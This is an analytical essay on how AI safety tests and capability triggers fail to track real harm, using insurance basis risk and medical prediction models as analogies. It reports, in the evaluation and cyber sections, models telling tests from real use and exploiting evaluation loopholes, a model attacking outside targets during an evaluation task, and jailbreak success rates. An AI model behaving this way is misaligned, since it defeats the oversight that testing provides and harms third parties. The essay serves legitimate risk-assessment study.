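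### How much the trial rules out

The trial's finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence against a benefit from AI than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but almost nobody succeeded in either group. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. In a later analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

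How reassuring this is depends on how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning such trials around the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns, and give a factor of five as an example. The pooled range makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for these novices and models, but it doesn't settle whether uplift could reach a doubling, which might be enough for a regulator to act.

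The ratio also doesn't measure expected harm, which depends on the difference between the two success rates and on the number of people who try. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and a rise from 10 to 50 per cent are both fivefold, but among 1,000 attempts the first adds 4 successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite after a single success with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that a model has given people a new ability. It is reasonable to investigate such a result, but in a small trial the success could be luck.

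A large uplift need not raise the overall danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would follow, for example, if a quarter of today's risk came from people like these novices, and that part grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and many of them had probably misjudged this link before. Respondents to the survey run alongside the trial had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

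The trial tested only some of the steps that lead to harm. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. Those choices probably made success easier for both groups. In other ways, the trial may understate the danger. The models it used are now well over a year old. Also, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have got more help. The trial excluded trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, so a model's knowledge may add more to what they can do.

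Automation could also make it easier for anyone to turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early projects in which AI designs experiments and people carry them out, and says that machines may eventually do the laboratory work too. If so, novices could become more dangerous without any change in a model's score on a virology test.

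### A gap in both directions

The laboratory trial suggests that written scores can overstate danger, causing false alarms when users can't turn a model's ability into results. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, to which over 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) emphasise the opposite problem, that tests can miss danger. They found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until people are using the model.

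Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that the help would have been modest, but the companies were not necessarily wrong to act. They had to decide before the trial's results were available, and a small chance of a very large harm can justify a safeguard. The trial ran for eight weeks and took another six months to appear in print, and two newer models came out while it was under way.

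Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save time by predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past human trials and run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a set level. But large human trials are rare. A statistical model fitted to written tests would have predicted a big effect in the laboratory, and one good laboratory trial is not enough to fit another model.

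### A network with nobody defending it

A cyberattack requires no laboratory, and a model can carry out the whole attack itself. The best evidence of this ability comes from a cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for practice attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

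The range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It represents a company network that follows many good security practices, and unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
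| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three test conditions that made the attack easier than it would be in the world. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In the chain, the first two conditions mean a 100 per cent chance that safeguards fail and a 100 per cent chance that defenders do not respond. An outside attacker would have had to obtain the extra access some other way, and its effect on the result is harder to judge.

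Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for the test's purpose, because OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns what a model can do. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet that threshold. However, the score of 12 out of 12 does not measure the chance that a criminal with the public version could break into a real company.

Two models with perfect scores can also differ in ways that matter to defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10 per cent chance of catching an intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would escape detection about 1 per cent of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20 per cent. Both models solved the range every time, but the faster one would be about 18 times as likely to succeed against this hypothetical team. A trigger that records only whether a model solved the range would rate the two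 as equally dangerous.

Other targets are harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the same model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the hard ones. So even without considering the attacker and defenders, how well a model can hack depends a good deal on the target.

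### Attacks on real networks

Until the autumn of 2026, there was little sign that real attacks were increasing in line with the models' growing ability. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, Martin (2026) again reported a surge in newly discovered flaws but no corresponding rise in their exploitation, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

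Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were using software frameworks, originally meant for testing a network's defences, that let an AI agent carry out much of the attack. Attackers reportedly used one of these frameworks, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This may explain why the November reports differ, because attackers seem to have been using AI to find old weaknesses faster rather than to exploit the many newly discovered ones.

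These attacks look quite unlike the Zero Energy test, which asked whether a model could find its own way into a well-protected network. The NCSC describes tools that do familiar things faster, at larger scale and at lower cost, often with cheap open models. That mainly increases the number of attempts. If attackers make ten times as many attempts and each has the same chance of success, the harm is ten times greater, but the model's score on a cyber range does not change.

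A capability threshold set at the level of the Astra models could therefore miss much of the damage that AI is already helping to cause. How much it would miss is unclear, because some attackers buy access through illegal resellers and may be getting stronger models that way. The evidence also does not show that the Critical rating was a false alarm, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only in November, with safeguards, and an attack that uses its full ability might look very different from those the NCSC has seen so far.

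The harm an ability causes also depends on defenders. According to the NCSC, current frameworks create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so an alert security team can detect them fairly easily, but future versions may be stealthier. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, also argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Defenders could have less time to respond even if the number of capable attackers stays the same.

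Some harm needs no human attacker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets although their instructions were only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In simulations with its cyber classifiers turned off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. For this kind of harm, N is the number of times somebody gives a capable agent a task that could lead it to cause harm, rather than the number of criminals. If an agent attacks an outside target in one task out of 10,000 (an invented rate), a developer that runs 100,000 such tasks should expect ten attacks, even with no malicious users.

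### How often safeguards fail

Developers often summarise their safeguards with a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. In tests reported by Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work. But OpenAI found that the same model refused only 59 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks.

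The jailbreaks probably account for most of that difference. In the tests that Axios describes, a version of Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails still responded to only 2 per cent of requests. The model itself refused nearly all of them, and jailbreaks are designed to overcome those refusals. An estimate of P(S | R) should therefore use the requests a capable attacker would make, rather than the ones that are easiest to collect.

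A model's failure rate on a single attempt is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its jailbreak tests, so on a single attempt it fails about a fifth as often as Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, at least one would get through 59 per cent of the time with Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and more than 99 per cent of the time with Sol. Astra's advantage would shrink from nearly fivefold to less than twofold. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so an attacker may not get ten equally good chances.

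For a developer that wants to know how much harmful material its model produces in ordinary use, the frequency of each kind of request matters too. The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests a simple adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all real requests that fall into a category. Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, so the numbers are useful only as an example. They took the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column is this report's own calculation from those inputs.

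| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm** | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| **Hate and toxicity** | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| **Violence and extremism** | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| **Sexual content** | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last two results differ from the review's, which are 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and extremism and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Recalculating from the review's own inputs gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and extremism and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. This makes sexual content, rather than violence and extremism, the largest source of unrefused requests.

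The method still works after the correction. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse sexual requests about seven times as often as requests about self-harm, and weighting by prevalence widens the gap to about 800-fold. The plain average of the four refusal rates is 89.6 per cent, while the prevalence-weighted average is 84.6 per cent. The share of harmful requests that get through is therefore about 50 per cent higher with weighting than without it.

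Prevalence weighting can badly understate the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose that one request in ten million seeks help with a weapon and the model refuses 99 per cent of them. Unrefused weapons requests would then make up only one in a billion of all requests, too few to show up in a table like this one. But if answering a weapons request does on average 100 million times as much harm as answering a sexual one, because a few answers lead to disaster, the weapons requests account for about eleven times as much expected harm. Each category therefore needs a third factor, the average harm from a request that gets through. Estimating it requires assessing the rest of the chain, from the attacker's resources to the defenders' response.

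The prevalence figures also have to match the product being evaluated and the people who use it. Someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to appear in a public collection of chats, and an agent with access to a company's network receives different requests than a general chatbot does. Astra's 91.5 per cent is a share of OpenAI's test set, and it isn't weighted by how often people try each kind of jailbreak. OpenAI could estimate those weights from its own usage logs, but outsiders would need the company to publish them.

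## Measuring the mismatch when harms are rare

Nobody can estimate most of the links between a model's ability and harm well enough to multiply the estimates with confidence. Insurers can often avoid this problem with a back test, but that requires many past losses and a measure suited to the losses that matter most.

### Two contracts and five measures

In an invented 100-year record, a farmer loses nothing in 69 years, 50 in each of 30 moderate years, and 100 in the worst year. Contract A pays 50 in each of the moderate years but nothing in the worst one. Contract B pays the full 100 in the worst year but pays 50 in only 21 of the moderate years. Neither contract pays in a year without a loss, and each costs a third more than its average annual payment.

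| Measure | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation between loss and payment** | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| **Share of variance left uncovered** | 17% | 34% |
| **Miss rate over all losses** | 3% | 29% |
| **Probability of catastrophic basis risk** | 100% | 0% |
| **Catastrophic performance ratio** | 0 | 6.5 |

Contract A looks better on the first three rows, although it fails completely in the one year that could ruin the farmer. Those measures mostly reflect the 30 moderate years, so one disaster barely affects them.

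Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ignores scale, so a contract that paid a tenth as much every year would have the same correlation. Morsink and colleagues also object that correlation gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although a miss does far more damage to a poor farmer.

The share of variance left uncovered is Var(L − P)/Var(L), where L is the loss and P the payment. This measure accounts for the size of payments, but it treats overpayment as being as bad as underpayment. Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, simulates frost insurance in three regions and includes one very generous contract, whose average payment is 29 times the average loss it covers. That contract almost never pays the buyer less than the loss, yet the remaining variance is about 44 times the variance without insurance. The contract would be a terrible purchase, but a reader couldn't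 tell from the 44 alone that its fault is overpayment.

The probability of catastrophic basis risk is the chance that a policyholder receives no payment after a catastrophic loss. It is the miss rate with harm restricted to catastrophes, which Morsink and colleagues define in their example as losses of more than 70 per cent of average production. The measure counts only whether a payment arrived, so even a token payment counts as protection.

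Their second indicator takes account of the amount:

catastrophic performance ratio = expected claim payment in case of catastrophic loss / commercial premium

Insurance products that return the same amount on average can pay very different amounts after a catastrophe. Morsink and colleagues compare two products that each pay back 80 cents per dollar of premium over all years. If one pays an average of $1.10 per dollar of premium after a catastrophe and the other pays $6, those payments are 1.4 and 7.5 times the products' overall average payments. The ratio of catastrophe payments to premiums is still an average, so a ratio of 6 could mean that half the ruined farmers receive 12 times their premium and the rest receive nothing. For an AI safety rule, which has no premium, a similar ratio would divide the harm the rule averts in catastrophic cases by the rule's cost.

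Assa argues for reporting the whole distribution of loss minus payment, with separate curves for shortfalls and overpayments. Each curve gives the chance that the gap exceeds a given size. The chance of a shortfall above 40 is 1 per cent under contract A and 9 per cent under contract B. The chance of one above 60 is still 1 per cent under A but zero under B. The curves show the farmer this trade-off between the likelihood and size of shortfalls, but they don't determine which contract is better.

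Counting misses and false alarms separately matters because they can cancel out in an average. *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* scores each miss as minus one and each false alarm as plus one, then averages the scores. In its simulation of 100 contracts over 1,000 years, the averages for individual contracts ranged from −0.201 to 0.203, while the average for the whole portfolio was 0.005. An insurer that holds all 100 contracts may care about the portfolio average, but a farmer with an unpaid loss gains nothing from a false alarm on someone else's contract. Similarly, a safety test that passes one dangerous model and blocks one harmless model would have an average error of zero.

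### Why the worst cases fit least well

The invented contracts were built to make a point, but Assa's simulation of frost damage produces a similar pattern. In the region most exposed to frost, the correlation between loss and payment is 0.45 when the insurance covers losses above the 90th percentile, 0.34 above the 95th and 0.15 above the 99th. The loss is the value of the crop multiplied by the fraction destroyed, while the payment depends only on the fraction. Because that fraction can't exceed one, the payment has a ceiling, and a frost that hits an unusually valuable crop leaves a large gap between loss and payment.

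Once a model has saturated a test, it can keep improving, or people can connect it to more valuable systems, without any change in its score. The score also doesn't measure how much is at stake where people use the model.

*Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) concludes that, for losses with heavy tails, an index needs tail dependence, meaning that extreme readings tend to coincide with extreme losses. Ordinary correlation can't show whether an index has it. Assa demonstrates this by simulating temperatures in the three frost regions. Two versions of the simulation have almost the same correlation between regions, about 0.29, but all three regions have a one-in-twenty cold season at the same time about once in 590 years in one version and about once in 137 years in the other.

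*Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* reaches the more comforting conclusion that the severity of a disaster has no significant effect on basis risk. But its simulation sets every loss and every payment at one unit, so a severe disaster can't cause a loss larger than the payment it triggers. The result is a reason to worry less about whether a severe storm reaches the weather station, but it has no bearing on how much of the damage a payment covers.

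Short records can also mislead. For losses above the 95th percentile in Assa's most exposed region, overpayments occur in about 8 per cent of years and shortfalls in about 4 per cent. In 25 years, a buyer would typically see two overpayments and one shortfall, and might think the contract generous. Over longer periods the shortfalls become larger than the overpayments, with a one-in-200-year shortfall of about 70 and a one-in-200-year overpayment of 38. The early record of a safety trigger could mislead people in the same way, because its false alarms would appear years before the catastrophe it misses.

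### Livestock insurance in northern Kenya

An index can differ from one policyholder's loss because it measures the average loss badly, or because that policyholder's loss is not average. Suppose that satellite data predicts the death of 22 per cent of the livestock in a district, that 30 per cent actually die, and that one herder loses 50 per cent. Of the 28-point gap between her loss and the index, 8 points are design error and 20 are individual variation. With L for her loss, A for the district average and I for the index, the variance of the gap over many seasons is

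Var(L − I) = Var(A − I) + Var(L − A) + 2Cov(A − I, L − A).

The first term is design risk, and a better index can reduce it. The second is individual variation, which no district-wide index can remove. The last term accounts for any correlation between the two kinds of error.

Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016), in *Index insurance quality and basis risk*, measured both parts for a livestock insurance policy in northern Kenya, using household data from eight half-year seasons. The policy used a formula to predict livestock death rates from satellite readings of how green the pasture was, and it paid for predicted deaths above 15 per cent. Full cover cut the risk from large shared shocks by an average of 63 per cent, but households still kept an average of 69 per cent of their original risk from large losses.

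These figures are compatible because large shared shocks made up only about a fifth of the risk from large losses, according to the working paper *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2014). Removing 63 per cent of that fifth would cut the total by only 13 per cent. The actual cut was 31 per cent because the index also paid in some seasons when average losses were below 15 per cent but many households lost more than that. Part of the benefit therefore came from payments that look like false alarms at the district level.

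Jensen and colleagues compared the index with average losses in four districts over the eight seasons. Of the 32 cases, eight were false alarms and four were misses, although the designers had fitted the formula to historical livestock deaths specifically to reduce basis risk. Variation between individual households still mattered much more than these errors, and location, herd size, income and other household features explained very little of it. The study followed 736 households that had animals throughout. This excludes herders who lost everything, so the worst shocks are probably under-represented. The 63 and 69 per cent figures also leave out the cost of the premium.

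For AI, the closest thing to a district is all the uses of one model. Design error is the gap between the harm a test score implies and the average harm across those uses, while individual variation is how far one use departs from that average. A bank that lets an agent move money faces a different risk from a student who asks the same model about history, even though the test score is the same for both. Better tests of the model would not reduce that difference. A regulator concerned with total harm could ignore individual variation if every use did a little harm, because the differences would average out, but not if a single use can cause most of the harm.

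The Kenyan study also found that the size of the area an index covers matters. The share of risk that neighbours had in common was, on average, more than twice as high within 16 small localities as across the whole region. It was below 15 per cent in five localities and above 40 per cent in four. A trigger for one type of use, such as agents with access to company networks, might likewise follow harm more closely than a trigger for the whole model. Checking this would take harm data for each type of use, so the narrower trigger would be harder to validate.

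### The named hazard and all harm

Morsink and colleagues describe Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana who borrows to buy better seed and pays 100 cedis to insure her crop against drought. Locusts damage the crop early in the season, and floods then destroy it. The policy pays nothing, and Angela still has to repay her loan. This is a complete miss if the policy is judged against all crop losses, but not a miss if it is judged only against drought, the hazard named in the contract.

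They call a trigger's mismatch with the named hazard "insured peril basis risk" and its mismatch with all losses "production smoothing basis risk". A developer might run an excellent test for help with biological weapons and correctly find no danger, and criminals might then use the model for a devastating cyberattack. The developer can fairly claim that its biological trigger did not miss, but the public has still suffered a catastrophe without warning.

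Performance on the named hazard shows whether a test works, which is what people improving that test need to know. Anyone judging whether a developer's triggers protect the public needs to know how they perform across all serious harm. Morsink and colleagues consider it irresponsible to sell drought insurance where floods cause most losses just because it is cheaper and easier to design. A safety framework that covers only the hazards with convenient tests has the same fault.

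The named-hazard measure also requires knowing the cause of every loss. The Indian crop data recorded how much farmers lost but not why, so Morsink and colleagues could calculate only the mismatch between the trigger and losses from all causes. AI incident records would have the same limit if they described the damage but didn't establish what the model contributed to it.

### Five harms and no misses

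Suppose that five AI catastrophes have occurred, and that a trigger was met before each of them. The observed miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate were x, the chance of five hits in a row would be (1 − x)⁵, assuming the cases are independent. This chance falls to 5 per cent when x is 45 per cent, so a miss rate of nearly one-half would still be consistent with the record. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general formula for the upper limit after n trials with no failures:

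upper limit = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Here c is the confidence level, 0.95 in the table.

| Harms, all preceded by the trigger | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| **5** | 45% |
| **10** | 26% |
| **29** | 10% |
| **59** | 5% |
| **299** | 1% |

One miss among the five would raise the limit to 66 per cent. If catastrophes happened every two years, collecting 29 of them would take 58 years. Long before then, the early cases would come from AI models nobody used any more. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes a similar point about medicine, where patients and treatments change and every prediction model has a usually unstated expiry date.

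Insurers face this problem with a single policy that pays once a decade, and Morsink and colleagues recommend pooling similar products. The Indian study did this to obtain 148 bad years from nine years of weather. Regulators could likewise pool results across developers and models if the triggers were similar enough.

Pooled cases are rarely independent, though. One drought ruins crops in many places, and one flaw in a popular test could let several dangerous models through. Kaur uses a standard correction for such clustering:

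effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the correlation within clusters. India has 148 bad years, and grouping them by calendar year gives m = 16.4. If ρ were 0.2 (an invented value), they would provide as much information as about 36 independent cases, and the margin of error on the 51 per cent miss rate would double from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

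The same arithmetic limits what a clean safety test can establish about a model. Kaur calculates that if a model produces no harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent. A model that produced harm once in 100 prompts would almost certainly fail such a test, but one with a rate of once in 1,000 would pass 59 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. The 0.57 per cent limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it sets no limit on harm in use without some further reason to think that real requests resemble them.

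Published results often omit what readers need for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Google result allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as the number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without counts is even less useful, because one failure in 250 also rounds to 0%.

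### When a precaution hides the harm

More data would not be enough, because a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. In the earlier invented example, 100 of the 10,000 models tested were dangerous. The test raised an alarm for 80 of the dangerous models and 990 of the harmless ones. The example now also assumes that every dangerous model causes harm unless someone takes a precaution, and that developers act on every alarm.

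| | No precautions | Precautions work 90% of the time | Precautions always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms after an alarm** | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| **Harms without an alarm** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Apparent miss rate** | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| **Alarms that harm appears to confirm** | 7.5% | 0.7% | 0% |

The test is equally accurate in all three columns. As the precautions improve, they prevent more of the harms it correctly predicts, so the record shows fewer of its successes but all of its misses. Eventually the test seems useless, and an official who looked only at the record might abolish it when it was doing the most good.

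Hospitals have this problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. An alert leads to treatment, the patient recovers, and the alert looks wrong. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, which examines models for Covid-19, calls this the "prediction paradox". If treatment follows an alert with probability a and works with probability e, the number of visible hits is multiplied by 1 − ae. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* varies these two probabilities to show their effect on a model's measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a drop in measured accuracy after deployment can be a sign of benefit, while steady accuracy can accompany harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will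 die and the model will look highly accurate.

If a trigger was met before all five catastrophes, then each time the precautions either failed or were not taken. Effective precautions prevent only catastrophes that the trigger preceded, so the record should over-represent misses, and finding none is somewhat more reassuring than the 45 per cent figure alone. A bias in the other direction may offset this, because people watch a model more closely after an alarm, and harm from a model that passed its tests may go unnoticed or be blamed on something else.

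Counting every alarm that led to action as a harm prevented would be a mistake, because it would make the trigger right by definition. The Covid-19 review found a version of this error in models that predicted "death or intensive care". Such models give high scores not only to patients in imminent danger but also to those whom doctors had already prioritised for intensive care.

A randomised comparison avoids the error. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) describes one that compares outcomes between patients whose doctors receive the alerts and patients whose doctors don't. A platform could do the same with alerts for spam or minor fraud, but a developer couldn't justify it for models that appear able to help build weapons, because it would have to release a random half of them.

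Some monitoring is possible without randomisation. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that untreated patients can provide valid evidence under certain conditions. One is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. Another is that any bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. The AI equivalent would compare models with the same score where only one developer added safeguards. The comparison would mislead if that developer added them because of worrying signs that the score left out, which is quite likely.

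Insurance has a similar problem. Some livestock policies pay early in a drought so that herders can buy feed and keep their animals alive. If the policy works, few animals die, so comparing payments with deaths would make the payments look like false alarms. Morsink and colleagues suggest instead comparing payments with what herders had to spend. The equivalent for a safety trigger would be to check whether the precaution was needed, for example by testing a copy of the model without safeguards in a sealed environment.

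### Substitutes for a record of catastrophes

Near-misses are the most natural substitute for disasters as evidence, because they are more common and can still be counted when a precaution works. Suppose investigators find 40 occasions when somebody stopped a model that had begun something dangerous, and a trigger had been met before 36 of them. The apparent miss rate is 10 per cent, with an upper limit of about 21 per cent, which is far more informative than an estimate from five catastrophes. But a near-miss is recorded only if somebody notices it. If staff recorded 90 per cent of the near-misses that followed an alarm and 30 per cent of the others, a true miss rate of 25 per cent would appear as 10 per cent. The calculated limit of 21 per cent would be too low, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

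Kaur recommends a staged trial, in which testers run the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and count how often the test detects it. Developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. If a test flagged 59 of 59 independent reference models, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate for dangers of that kind was below 5 per cent. The test might still miss a danger that nobody knew how to build into a reference model. It might also miss a model that behaves better when it detects signs of testing, if the reference models did not behave this way.

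Staged trials can also show how much harm a safeguard prevents. *R-BED* proposes running the same tests with the safeguard on and off, then dividing the upper limit of the estimated harm rate with it by the lower limit without it. If 60 of 100 staged attacks succeed without the safeguard and 3 of 100 succeed with it, the raw figures suggest that 5 per cent of the danger remains. The cautious calculation gives about 15 per cent (7.6 per cent divided by 51 per cent). This method is probably the best available way to deal with unseen harm, provided the staged attacks resemble real ones.

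Less severe harms, such as ordinary fraud or small data breaches, supply many more real cases, but it is hard to extrapolate from them to catastrophes. In Assa's simulation, payments tracked losses much less closely in extreme cases than in merely bad ones, and a trigger that predicts petty fraud may rely on signs that are absent before a catastrophe. An analyst could group incidents by severity and check whether the miss rate rises with it. A rising rate would be a reason not to apply the average to catastrophes, while a steady one would be mildly encouraging.

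Expert estimates can fill the remaining gap, but they should not be presented as data. A simple way to show how much they contribute is to treat the experts' opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose that experts expect a miss rate of 20 per cent, and are about as confident as if they had seen two misses in ten cases. Combining this with five real harms and no misses gives an average estimate of 13 per cent (2/15) and an upper limit of about 30 per cent. Without the ten imaginary cases, the upper limit would be 45 per cent. The experts may also be wrong, as were the forecasters who expected far more novices to succeed in the laboratory trial than did.

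Medicine often relies on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for survival because they are available sooner. As Kaur notes, a surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Prediction alone is not enough to justify a treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial found that patients taking the drugs died at a higher rate than those taking a placebo.

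The stricter check is whether treatments that change the surrogate also change the outcome by a corresponding amount. Researchers look for this pattern across many trials, and they don't assume that a surrogate validated for one type of drug will work for another. For AI, this would mean applying several safeguards and measuring how far each one lowers a model's test score and how far it lowers people's success at a harmless version of the dangerous task. A safeguard that removed facts from a model might lower its score on a virology test but make little difference in a laboratory, where novices mostly lacked practical skill. The laboratory trial did part of this by comparing people with and without AI. Repeating it with safeguards of different strengths would show whether lowering the score also reduces the danger.

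## How developers respond to being measured

Staged trials and counts of near-misses can estimate a trigger's error rate only if being measured doesn't change how people behave. Likewise, index insurance limits moral hazard only while policyholders can't tamper with the rain gauge.

### Silicone in the rain gauges

Two farmers in south-eastern Colorado had federal insurance that pays when less rain falls than usual, and between July 2016 and June 2017 they tampered with rain gauges to make it look as if less had fallen. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024), one farmer covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over their collection buckets. The other usually laid a plough's disc blade over a gauge in Lamar. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal agency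 that runs the National Weather Service.

Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges and went to prison, one for two months and the other for six. They agreed to pay more than $6.5 million, including $3.5 million to settle civil claims and $3.1 million in restitution. The estate of a whistleblower who had brought one of the civil claims was due about $500,000.

The farmers had to tamper with somebody else's instruments, and a cut wire is hard to explain innocently. An AI developer that tests its own model can shift the result through ordinary decisions, such as which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow and when to stop testing. Each decision can have an innocent explanation, and a team under pressure may favor the same result in all of them without anyone intending to deceive.

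The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any trigger whose designers estimated the link between index and harm before anyone had a reason to move the index.

In the invented bell-curve test from earlier, a threshold of 50 missed 16 of 100 dangerous models. Suppose that every developer whose model scores between 50 and 55 finds a way to get it below 50. The rule then works as if the threshold were 55, and it misses 31. An official who tracked only the share of alarms that are correct would think the test had improved, because that share rises from 5 to 9 per cent as false alarms fall from 1,571 to 661.

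### Two kinds of effort

Economists have studied this problem in workplaces. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. George Baker analysed pay based on a measure that differs from what the employer wants. A similar small model, with invented numbers, can describe a safety score.

A developer does an amount a of real safety work and an amount g of gaming, which is work that only raises the score. The score is a + kg, so a unit of real work adds one point and a unit of gaming adds k points. The two kinds of work cost the developer a²/2 + g²/2, so each extra unit of either kind costs more than the last. Society gains 1 from each unit of real work and nothing from gaming. The developer receives a reward b for each point, such as money or an earlier release.

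1. The developer maximises b(a + kg) − a²/2 − g²/2. One more unit of real work brings in b and costs a, so the developer stops at a = b. One more unit of gaming brings in kb and costs g, so g = kb.
2. Society's surplus is the value of the safety work minus the cost of all the work. (The reward cancels out if somebody else pays what the developer receives.) The surplus is therefore a − a²/2 − g²/2 = b − (1 + k²)b²/2.
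3. This is largest where its slope is zero, at 1 − (1 + k²)b = 0, which gives a best reward of b = 1/(1 + k²).
4. At that reward the surplus is 1/[2(1 + k²)]. Without gaming it would be 1/2, so society keeps a share of 1/(1 + k²).

| k | Best reward | Real safety work | Gaming | Score | Share of surplus kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| **0.5** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 80% |
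| **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 20% |
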